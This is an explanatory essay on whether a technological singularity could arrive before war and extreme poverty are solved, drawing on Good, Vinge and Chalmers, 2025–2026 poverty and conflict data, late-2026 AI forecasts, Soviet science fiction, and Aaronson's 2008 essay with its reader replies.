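# Could a technological singularity come before humanity has solved war and poverty?

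## What does the question ask?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades it was discussed mostly in science fiction, futurist writing and a small area of philosophy. As of late 2026, some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers within about a year.

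War and extreme poverty are long-standing planetary problems, meaning harms that affect humanity as a whole and persist because cooperation fails. Asking whether a singularity could come before humanity has solved them raises several questions: whether that order of events is possible, whether war and poverty could prevent a singularity, whether they could spoil its results, and which ought to come first.

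### Three meanings of "singularity"

The statistician I. J. Good described the central mechanism of a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

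The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it ten years later with an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The essay opens with the forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity, because people compete and the technology allows it.

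Later writers used the word in different senses, which the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes in *The Singularity* (2010). In the loose sense, a singularity is any technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable. In a very strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite. For example, if machines take two years to design successors that run twice as fast, those successors need one year for the same work, the next generation needs six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. Such an infinity is presumably physically impossible. Chalmers's core sense lies between these two and refers to Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not machines also get faster and whether or not anything becomes infinite.

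The answer depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant. The word could loosely describe the industrial revolution, which happened in a world full of war and poverty, and the question would then be trivial. In its strict sense, it describes something that probably cannot happen in any world. From here on, "singularity" has the core meaning. "Intelligence explosion" refers to the feedback process of AI improving AI that would produce a singularity, and "superintelligence" refers to AI far more capable than the best humans at practically all intellectual work.

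### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a formal argument, so that a sceptic would have to name the step that fails. He used three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

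1. People will build AI within centuries, if no defeater intervenes.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, if no defeater intervenes.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, if no defeater intervenes.

Superintelligence will therefore arrive within a few centuries, again if no defeater intervenes. Chalmers deliberately kept the time limits loose. In 2010 he thought human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the dispute over whether machines could be conscious.

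Chalmers argues mainly from the brain: if it is a machine, and people will one day be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, then they will be able to build human-level AI. He also argues from evolution that since a process without foresight produced human intelligence, designers with foresight should be able to do so much faster. He later gave this second argument a smaller role in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries. There he accepted that evolution may have needed extraordinary luck to produce intelligence, and that without such luck no one would be around to notice.

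The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the process to produce geniuses. Programmers can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer, and Chalmers counts machine learning, the source of today's leading AI systems, among the methods likely to be extendible.

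The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to superintelligence. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker and can build a successor with another 10 per cent gain, as can each machine after it. Intelligence then grows like compound interest, and 49 generations multiply it by more than a hundred. This works only under what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each gain is instead half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the machines can go on improving for ever but never get more than about 21 per cent above the original maker's level.

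Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He argued that the difference in their design ability is fairly small, yet Turing helped bring about the computer while the average person designs nothing important. This comparison between people is weak evidence for a law about machines. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require every improvement to have a certain minimum size. That answers the formal objection but, as Chalmers acknowledged, leaves open whether real improvements would stay that large.

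### What "absent defeaters" means

Each premise includes the clause "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. His example of a disaster is a nuclear war that sets technology back enormously. Disinclination means that people or machines could build a more intelligent successor but do not want to. Active prevention means that somebody uses law, money or military force to stop those who want to.

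Chalmers's definition of a defeater is narrower than it looks, because it excludes cases in which the capacity is missing. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would establish only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it, which is true of any event. Under the narrower definition, the argument would be wrong about a peaceful, rich and enthusiastic world whose machines stop improving because each gain is half the last, since that world has neither a defeater nor a singularity. The argument has some content because it could be wrong in this way. The distinction is sometimes unclear. Chalmers concedes that a shortage of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

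War fits the definition easily. Chalmers wrote that he could not rule out a global war that ends technological progress before AI or AI+ arrives. Poverty fits less clearly, because at most it resembles a shortage of resources, and Chalmers thought energy, money and other social resources would likely suffice for many generations of AI+. He considered disinclination and active prevention more likely than disaster to block a singularity. None of his premises requires peace or general prosperity.

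The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself through disease, environmental damage or weapons before it reaches a singularity. Chalmers replied, "Perhaps so, perhaps not," and said he was content with a conclusion that holds unless something such as a disaster prevents it. That condition greatly limits the argument's use as a forecast, because the argument includes no estimate of how likely a civilisation-wrecking war is. Such an estimate has to come from history and political science.

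### Four claims about war, poverty and the singularity

Disputes about which should come first, or which will, involve at least four claims:

- Possibility: a singularity can occur while war and poverty remain unsolved.
- Obstacle: as long as war and poverty remain unsolved, they will stop a singularity from occurring.
- Danger: if a singularity occurs while they remain unsolved, they will make it go badly.
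- Priority: humanity ought to solve them first.

A doctor in a war zone might accept only the possibility claim if she thinks that the laboratories are far from the fighting, that their machines will be safe, and that nobody has a duty to make them wait. She might accept only the obstacle claim if she expects war to wreck the research every time, but sees no special danger if it succeeded and no duty about the order. Or she might reject both claims because she thinks machine intelligence will reach a limit even in a world at peace. She could still believe that, if she is wrong about the limit, rival armies would use the machines to cause a catastrophe, while denying that anyone can have a duty to end all wars first. Or she could see no such danger and still insist that the money for data centres should go to her patients first.

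The possibility and obstacle claims cannot both be true. But the possibility claim is compatible with the weaker claim that a war *might* stop a singularity, which is roughly what Chalmers believes. The danger claim is a direct argument for priority only if people can choose the order of events. Vinge thought they could not. In his view, humans cannot prevent the singularity but can influence the conditions in which it starts, so a warning about war would be a reason to improve those conditions quickly.

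People can hold the solve-first view, the belief that solving war and poverty comes before a singularity, in three ways. They may predict that humanity *will* solve them first, hold that it *must* because otherwise no singularity can happen, or hold that it *ought* to. The opposing AI-first view is that superintelligence will or should come first and then help to solve war and poverty. Chalmers's conclusion alone does not establish that it would help. He listed an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion and an arms race of warring machines among the dangers. He also allowed that the ability that grows explosively may not be one people care about. Machines could become ever better at programming without becoming better at solving social problems or making peace.

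### War and poverty in 2025 and 2026

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. It estimates that 824 million people, or 10.1 per cent of the world's population, lived below that line in 2024, the latest year with enough survey data. It projects that the share will be 9.8 per cent in 2026, and its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number for that year at 811 million.

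Extreme poverty has fallen enormously over a lifetime. About 60 per cent of humanity was extremely poor in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, and much of the later decline took place in China and India. Around 2.3 billion people were still extremely poor in 1990, according to the World Bank's *Poverty* page. Progress has stalled over the past decade. The World Bank projects that, without stronger growth per head, more people will be in extreme poverty in 2030 than today, and it considers a further increase by 2050 likely on current trajectories. But it calculates that the rate would fall to 1.2 per cent by 2050 if every country could repeat South Korea's historical pace of poverty reduction.

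Overall economic growth has done little for those who remain poor. Between 1990 and 2026, average consumption rose by about 70 per cent worldwide but by 10 per cent among the extremely poor, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*. Part of that gap arises because anyone who gets past $3.00 a day is no longer counted as extremely poor. But the same analysis found that growth among the poorest people in Sub-Saharan Africa was close to zero between 2019 and 2025, which this effect does not explain.

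War has become more common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), the leading source of data on organised violence, has records going back to 1946. Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026) reports 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in any year on record. Eight were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Thirteen reached the level of war, which UCDP defines as at least 1,000 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

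*Conflict Trends* (Rustad, 2026), which uses the same data, reports that about 153,000 people died in battle in the 65 conflicts. The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for 94,700 of those deaths (about 62 per cent). Deliberate attacks on civilians killed about 76,500 more people, the highest figure since 1994, largely because of massacres around the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Fighting between groups such as drug cartels killed about 14,500. Uppsala University puts the total number of deaths from organised violence in 2025 at around 244,600.

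War and poverty increasingly occur in the same places. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87 per cent of extremely poor people will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in countries affected by conflict or fragile government, or in both. There is no agreed threshold for calling either problem solved, but with figures like these the choice hardly matters yet.

### How close AI is in late 2026

AI already speeds up the research that produces better AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone speeds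 up progress by a factor of 1.7. This is an early and modest form of the feedback that Good described, with human researchers still involved.

Based on that estimate, all the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In Chalmers's terms, such a system would be roughly AI+, not yet superintelligence.

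The forecast changed abruptly, so the new one deserves some caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly moved. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Their most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. The group published the new forecast in a hurry, and its most important input is partly a guess. Its methods also give different dates. The main model gives a median of February 2027 when fitted to the 1.7 figure, while a simple projection from workers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

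For extreme poverty to end before a superhuman AI researcher arrives, even on the later of those dates, some 800 million people would have to cross the $3.00 line in less than two years. The World Bank projects almost no progress before 2030. Anyone who predicts that humanity *will* solve poverty first must therefore expect the AI forecasts to be badly wrong, or expect a defeater. The forecasters assume no deliberate slowdown, which excludes disinclination and active prevention as defeaters, but not war.

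The forecasts could be badly wrong. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth a singularity needs is unlikely to last, and in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he calls the growth assumptions behind the idea "undersupported". A summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum gives one of his reasons: exponential increases in computing power have historically brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and protein folding. Since he wrote, METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up in 2026 has provided some evidence that AI contributes to its own improvement. It does not settle whether the gains will persist, because a 1.7-fold speed-up could occur early in a process that compounds or in one that levels off.

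## Why have some thinkers expected war and poverty to be solved first?

Versions of the solve-first view are older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. The writers who first held them were thinking about the unification of humanity or travel to the stars, and people only later applied similar reasoning to machine intelligence. Some of these writers predicted that peace would come, some treated it as a precondition for advanced technology, and others only gave advice, so evidence against the prediction may not count against the advice.

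### A single sphere of mind

The French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, in *The Formation of the Noosphere*, described human thought as a new layer of the planet, formed by thinking beings as the biosphere is formed by living things. He called this layer the noosphere, from the Greek word for mind, and included machines in it. Teilhard observed that nobody invents a locomotive or a radio in isolation, because every machine depends on others, and he thought that all the machines on earth were coming to form "a single, vast, organized mechanism". He also thought the noosphere was developing a brain of its own, made up of hundreds of millions of people thinking together with mechanical help. This resembles a singularity in some ways, although the intelligence that grows is collective and mostly human.

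In *Faith in Peace*, published in January 1947, Teilhard argued on biological grounds that peace was certain and "only a matter of time." In his view, the branches of an animal species spread apart and live independently, so they survive by supplanting one another. Human branches (races, peoples and nations) grow back together because people can reflect and communicate. Converging branches have to unite to survive, so the pressures that used to cause war begin to work for peace. Teilhard conceded that individuals can resist this process, but he did not believe that humanity as a whole could.

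Teilhard was very confident that peace would come, but he didn't say it would come before any particular technology. He described the worldwide network of machines as already forming while the great powers quarrelled at the conference table. His essay *Faith in Man* describes a new world being born "amid the convulsions of war". In *The Human Rebound of Evolution and its Consequences*, he expected planetary pressures to force humanity to unite sooner or later, but declined to forecast the stages or how long they would take.

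Teilhard's forecast is hard to test because it has no date. He explained the wars of his time as a clash between old disruptive forces and a deeper merger, and a follower could explain the record 65 conflicts of 2025 in the same way. He also dismissed the dream of a society living in "effortless ease" and described true peace as a sublimated form of war, in which people put the same energies into a common search.

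The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky used the word "noosphere" for a stage in the earth's history in which human thought and labour reshape the biosphere. In *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945), he wrote that humanity was entering this stage during a destructive world war. He was confident about the future because he believed that democratic ideals agreed with the laws of nature. Like Teilhard, he predicted that humanity would become a single whole.

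### Yefremov's reply to Leinster

The Soviet writer and palaeontologist Ivan Yefremov committed himself to an order of events. In *Ivan Efremov's Theory of Soviet Science Fiction*, Grebenschikov (1972) connects Yefremov's idea of "sociological evolution" with the noosphere. Yefremov disliked the many Western stories in which humanity annihilates itself in war and wanted to offer an alternative.

That alternative was the novel *Andromeda*, which a Soviet magazine serialised in 1957. It is set in a distant future in which humanity is one nation with one language and no central government, as Chumarova (2015) explains in *Ivan Efremov's Andromeda Nebula*. Earth belongs to the Great Circle, a union of planets that exchange scientific and cultural knowledge.

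In the novel, the historian Veda Kong broadcasts an account of Earth's history. During the Era of Disunity, nations fought constantly, and the defenders of the old economic order nearly caused a nuclear catastrophe. Communism then spread over the planet and ended poverty and hunger. Society redirected its effort from armies and weapons to science and better living conditions. Contact with other worlds came only after that. The broadcast itself shows why Yefremov thought unity mattered, because it takes 43 per cent of Earth's power, and power stations and factories all over the planet have to store energy for it.

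Two years later Yefremov made this sequence an explicit argument in the story *Cor Serpentis* (*The Heart of the Serpent*). SF Encyclopedia's *Yefremov, Ivan* describes it as an ideological reply to *First Contact* (1945), by the American writer Murray Leinster, in which a human ship and an alien ship meet in deep space. According to HiLobrow's *Golden Age Sci-Fi 75 (14)* (2016), the crews find they have much in common, but neither dares to leave in case the other follows it home, and both realise they may have to fight to the death. They solve the problem by exchanging ships, after each crew removes whatever could lead the other to its home planet, and they agree to meet again.

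The crew in Yefremov's *The Heart of the Serpent* read Leinster's story while waiting for their own first meeting with an alien ship. They find it absurd that people who can cross the galaxy would think like twentieth-century capitalists. (Yefremov's retelling leaves out the agreement to meet again.) The navigator, Kari Ram, is less sure. He points out that astronauts have found dead planets whose inhabitants destroyed themselves in atomic wars, and asks whether the approaching strangers might still be at that dangerous stage.

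"That is out of the question," replies the captain, Moot Ang. He argues that intelligent life could evolve only in a fairly stable environment, because global cataclysms would have cut the process short. Likewise, a society can build starships only after it has stabilised the conditions of life for all its members and ended war, so anyone who arrives in a starship must come from a peaceful world. Kari accepts this and adds that only a communist society could have done it.

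In Moot Ang's argument, war and exploitation must end before anyone can reach the stars. The argument also had a political purpose. In his introduction to the American edition, Isaac Asimov wrote that a Soviet author could safely write about an ideal society by presenting it as the result of continuing on the present path. The Spectator (1959) reported that the new Soviet science fiction was supposed to show readers "the progressive way forward". This political purpose doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why nobody on board objects to it for long.

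### Does advanced technology need a united planet?

Without the communism, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Very advanced technology requires cooperation across the whole planet.
2. People cannot cooperate on that scale while they are at war and many of them are in want.
3. A civilisation therefore ends war and want before it develops very advanced technology.

If superintelligence counts as very advanced technology, a singularity has to wait for peace and general prosperity.

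Events were already casting doubt on the first premise while *Andromeda* was being published. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead. The space age began as a by-product of the rivalry that was supposed to prevent it. War also drove the development of the atomic bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had said that building one would mean turning a whole country into a uranium-enrichment factory, and the Second World War led the United States, with help from its allies, to do roughly that.

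AI in 2026 looks more like these cases than like the Great Circle. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher on the pace of work at a single company. That company depends on other countries, since the most advanced chips are made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but this trade involves only a few countries and continued through the wars of 2025. All the world's data centres together use a few per cent of its electricity. The first premise would be much more plausible if building a superintelligence took 43 per cent of the world's power, as Veda Kong's broadcast does.

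The second premise wrongly assumes that cooperation depends on goodwill, so that fearful or selfish people can't achieve it. Leinster's crews cooperate while still afraid of each other, because they find an arrangement that makes treachery pointless. Asimov saw the psychology of shrewd business practice in the arrangement, and Yefremov's characters despise it for that reason. Rival states also make such arrangements, such as arms control treaties. The premise also assumes that because some people must cooperate, everyone must. An AI company needs investors, engineers, electricity and chips, but it doesn't need the consent of two armies fighting in Sudan.

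Claiming that unity is necessary only for the most advanced technology would not save the argument. The inhabitants of Kari's dead planets developed nuclear weapons before they had made peace, so even in Yefremov's universe some very powerful technologies arrive early. Starships come later, after a civilisation has survived long enough to become peaceful. The order of events therefore depends on whether superintelligence is more like nuclear weapons or starships. If it takes centuries of work by the whole planet, Moot Ang may be right that peace must come first, but if a company or a government can build it within a few years, it could arrive before peace, as nuclear weapons did.

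### Sagan's adolescence and Stent's golden age

For the astronomer Carl Sagan, the central issue was whether a civilisation survives its "technological adolescence", the period in which it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to live safely with that ability. In *Cosmos* (1980) he estimated that our galaxy may have only about ten technical civilisations at any one time if nearly all of them destroy themselves soon after they develop radio astronomy, but could have millions if one in a hundred survives its adolescence.

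Sagan's argument concerns what a civilisation needs to last a long time, and a civilisation could build superintelligence well before it met that condition. Even if every civilisation old enough to visit us were peaceful, that could be because the violent ones had all died out, and we could not infer which machines they had built beforehand. Akop Nazaretyan later developed the idea that violent civilisations eliminate themselves into a hypothesis about human history.

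Of these writers, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent came closest to predicting that humanity will solve poverty first. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that progress limits itself. People strive because life is insecure, but their success makes it secure, and children who grow up in affluence lose the drive that produced it. The arts and sciences also approach limits of their own. The result is a golden age of leisure in which progress ends.

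On this view, poverty ends first, but no singularity follows. Prosperity would be what Chalmers calls a defeater, preventing a singularity by leaving people disinclined to create one. So far this has not happened. The United States is one of the richest countries in history and home to the companies with the strongest AI models, and their staff have shown little sign of losing interest.

### Aaronson's essay and Porter's reply

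In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied a much milder form of the solve-first view directly to the singularity. He was responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to transcend biology by about 2045. Aaronson accepted that superintelligent AI and mind uploading might arrive within a century, but he thought them less likely than Kurzweil did. He denied that the possibility removed the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change.

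Aaronson's main reason for not spending his life on the singularity was that there are "vastly easier prerequisite questions" that nobody can yet answer. He meant research questions, not war and poverty. He compared the situation to P versus NP, the problem of whether every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists could state it perfectly but had no idea how to settle it, so they worked on easier problems that they would have to solve anyway. He recommended the same approach to anyone who asked how to build human-level AI or how to stop death.

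Aaronson also argued that the more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong one. He thought he could be more useful elsewhere, since a few others were already thinking about the singularity. He was also much gloomier about the present than Kurzweil, who saw steady progress with occasional interruptions. Aaronson saw a few fragile victories over malice, stupidity and greed, in a world that could now destroy itself so completely that nobody would be left to start again.

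In his last paragraph, Aaronson returns to war and poverty, describing a world in which millions die for trivial reasons and technology often fails to solve the most basic problems. As "a reasonable first step" before anyone uploads a brain, he advises spreading the ideas of the Enlightenment, which he reckoned had not yet reached 98 per cent of the world. He explained in a comment that he meant spreading a self-questioning, scientific attitude, not the cars and electric power it has produced.

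Mitchell Porter, a reader, objected to this order because he did not think humanity had "the luxury of first achieving universal human well-being" and only then dealing with truly advanced technology. He argued that people can divide the labour, so each should ask what matters most and where they can best contribute. He thought the singularity was decades away, and that the urgent task was to make sure the first intelligence far above the human level was also moral.

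Another reader, James Miller, doubted that the first step was the easier one. He thought it might be harder to change how 98 per cent of humanity thinks, against the wishes of many governments and religions, than to reach a singularity. A reader called Travis suggested that social progress is slower because people find it harder to agree on politics. If Aaronson posted a correct proof, his readers would soon accept it, but they would probably never agree on how to fix the world politically.

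Aaronson conceded to Miller that getting everyone on earth "fully up to speed with the Enlightenment" was obviously not a prerequisite for further technological progress. But he thought that reaching more people would help progress and, more importantly, make people more likely to apply the results "to sane ends".

### How the timetable changed

The disagreement between Aaronson and Porter depended heavily on when human-level AI would arrive. Aaronson wrote that if someone forced him "at gunpoint" to guess, he would say it would take "many more centuries or millennia", unless some unforeseen breakthrough changed the terms of the question. With that much time, little is lost by spreading the Enlightenment first, but if AI is a few years away, doing so means spreading the Enlightenment instead of addressing AI.

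Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied that Aaronson was confusing ignorance with knowledge. He argued that a problem feeling distant because nobody knows how to solve it isn't evidence of when it will be solved. Aaronson answered that he was only stating a probability. He also thought AI was like cancer or climate change, a problem with a million little keys, each opening a door to more, rather than a single key.

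Later events have supported Yudkowsky on this point. In 2008 Aaronson had asked how anyone could prepare for something centuries away, and whether the preparations might do more harm than good. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a blog post of November 25, 2026, after a run of AI results in his own field, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". He had used P versus NP as his example of a question so hard that no one could say how far off the answer was, though his remark doesn't give a date for human-level AI.

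He also wrote in 2008 that superhuman intelligence might be hard to define, but that one clear sign would be the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in a second or less. Mathematicians and AI together proved it in November 2026, but his test was about speed. William Newman, another of Aaronson's readers, had called the bar much higher than necessary, because he thought machines ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would be enough for a singularity.

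Given the short AI timelines forecast in 2026, there is little reason to expect war and poverty to be solved first. Teilhard gave no date, the affluent societies Stent described have not lost their drive, and Yefremov's precondition assumes that worldwide unity is needed, which does not appear true of AI research. If the forecasts are badly wrong and AI takes centuries, humanity might still end war and poverty first, but the reason would be that it had enough time. None of these arguments shows that war and poverty must end before machine intelligence can arrive.

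The view holds up better as a condition for a good outcome. Aaronson's remark about sane ends does not depend on a timetable, because the attitudes of the people who control a powerful technology affect its use whenever it arrives. Sagan's condition also applies to a civilisation that already has superintelligence, as does Kari's worry about worlds that acquire great power before they give up war. A reader of Aaronson's essay, signing as ScentOfViolets, described how the condition is likely to fail for poverty. Technology could already relieve much human misery, the reader argued, but people do not choose to use it for that. The reader predicted that when some people can live extremely long and healthy lives, many others will still have no indoor plumbing and will live on two dollars a day.

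None of this shows that war and poverty must end completely before a singularity can go well. Aaronson thought that reaching more people made a good outcome more likely, which suggests that fewer wars and less poverty would improve the odds even if neither problem were solved. Anyone who accepts both that condition and the forecasts of 2026 should expect a singularity to begin in circumstances that Yefremov's astronauts thought impossible and Sagan thought dangerous.

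## Can AI take off in a world that is still poor and unequal?

Yefremov's captain believed that a society with widespread poverty could not build a starship. The equivalent claim about AI is easier to check, because company accounts and customs records document the industry. An intelligence explosion would need a growing supply of chips, electricity, capital, researchers and data, and poverty might limit any of these. Poverty might also slow AI indirectly, if too few people can afford what AI produces or if those who lose out turn against it.

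### What AI consumes and who supplies it

Computing capacity is the easiest input to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew faster, by a factor of 4.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

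Most of this capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there, and about 10 per cent in China. Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held over 70 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, and Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad.

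More countries take part in making the chips. Production depends on Taiwan's factories and their Dutch machines, on American designers, and on memory that comes largely from South Korea. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that Asia supplies 65 per cent of AI-related exports, a broad category that includes semiconductors and much other digital equipment. Malaysia is among the ten largest exporters, so the supply chain reaches beyond the richest countries, though not to the poorest.

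In *Godseed*, the computer scientist Eray Özkural (2014) doubted that a singularity would happen at all. He argued that no single nation or "megacorporation" could produce one, because rapid technological change on that scale needs the whole world to cooperate. He was right that no country makes advanced AI chips alone, but perhaps a dozen economies are enough to make them.

More than 600 million people in poor countries have no electricity at home, but this does not leave American data centres short of power, because AI companies look for it near their own sites. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares to the consumption of New York State.

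The capital also comes from a small group. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). By comparison, the 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day together consume at most about $890 billion a year in dollars adjusted for the low prices they pay, and far less at market exchange rates. Four companies' investment is therefore on the same scale as the total consumption of a tenth of humanity, and the companies do not need those people as savers or customers.

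AI developers get much of their data from the internet, which the poorest people use least. Poverty has made some of that data cheaper to label. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text so that OpenAI could teach its systems to avoid such text.

Of the inputs to AI, poverty most plausibly restricts the supply of researchers. The United States and China have the most top AI researchers, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which cites *The Economist*. Good researchers are scarce. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to people he wanted to hire. Some people who could have eased this shortage presumably grew up too poor to study.

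### Factories, bombs and moon landings

Earlier technological leaps also took place amid poverty. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that in 1820, when Britain was industrialising, about three-quarters of the world's people could not afford minimal food, heating and shelter. Robert Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Most of the difference went to profits, and Allen argued that owners reinvested these profits to finance further industrialisation. British railway investment peaked in 1847, the worst year of a famine that killed about a million people in Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom.

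The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, and a famine in 1946 and 1947 killed at least a million more. The country tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, with help from spies in the American project, and launched Sputnik eight years later. The government gave its weapons programmes priority for scientists, materials and electricity, even when this left little for everyone else.

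About 24 million people in the United States were officially poor in 1969. The day before Apollo 11 left for the moon, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy came to the launch site with several hundred protesters and two mule-drawn wagons. He told Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, that a fifth of the nation lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care. Paine replied that he would not push the launch button if that could solve poverty in America. He also called NASA's technical advances "child's play" compared with the human problems Abernathy was raising. Abernathy prayed for the astronauts, and Apollo 11 launched on schedule the next day.

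The following year a nun working in Zambia, Sister Mary Jucunda, asked the NASA scientist Ernst Stuhlinger how he could propose spending billions on a voyage to Mars while children were starving. Stuhlinger answered with a story about a German count who gave generously to the poor but also paid a man to grind lenses. The townspeople complained that the money should go to victims of the plague. The lenses led to the microscope, which Stuhlinger said did more against disease than the count's alms could have. He added that if Congress cut the space budget, it would not send the savings to the hungry.

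Stuhlinger was defending a choice about priorities, and his story works only because the lenses turned out to be useful. The country was able to go to the moon while people argued about whether it should, which is what matters for the obstacle claim. Along with the British and Soviet cases, Apollo refutes the strict claim that a society must end poverty before it can make a great technological advance.

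These cases can't show that poverty never slows technology, because people remember them for having succeeded. Zambia, where Sister Mary Jucunda lived, had a would-be space programme in the 1960s. A schoolteacher, Edward Makuka Nkoloso, trained recruits by rolling them downhill in an oil drum and asked UNESCO for £7 million, which he never received. (Historians disagree about how serious he was.) Zambia's poverty would have kept it from reaching the moon but did not keep the United States from doing so. The cases also can't show how much sooner a less unequal world would have got there.

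Apollo also shows that success can be brief. Public enthusiasm faded, the government had a war and social programmes to pay for, and NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970. AI depends much less on a yearly vote in Congress because private companies pay for most of it, but they will keep paying only while they expect somebody to buy the results.

### Will anyone be left to buy the products?

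In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, the software entrepreneur Martin Ford (2009) argued that automation could remove those buyers. Ford expected truly intelligent machines to take trillions of dollars to develop, which investors would provide only if they expected a healthy market. Most consumers have money to spend because they or someone who supports them has a job. But machines that can do routine jobs are much easier to build than a superintelligence, so they would arrive earlier. Mass unemployment would then destroy demand, investment would dry up, and technology "could essentially kill itself off" before a singularity. Ford concluded that society might first have to change how people get an income, which makes his argument an economic version of the solve-first view.

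To see how the mechanism works, suppose a small economy produces goods worth 100 a year. Workers earn 50 and spend it all. Owners receive the other 50 and spend 30 on consumption and 20 on new machines. Total spending is 100, so everything sells.

Now suppose that machines replace half the workers, and wages fall to a quarter of output. If owners still spend 50, total spending drops to 25 + 50 = 75. Firms cut production, which reduces wages again, and the decline continues until output equals wages (a quarter of output) plus the owners' 50. That happens at about 67, a third below the original level. If owners instead raise their spending to 75, total spending returns to 100, and output stays at its original level even though workers earn half as much as before.

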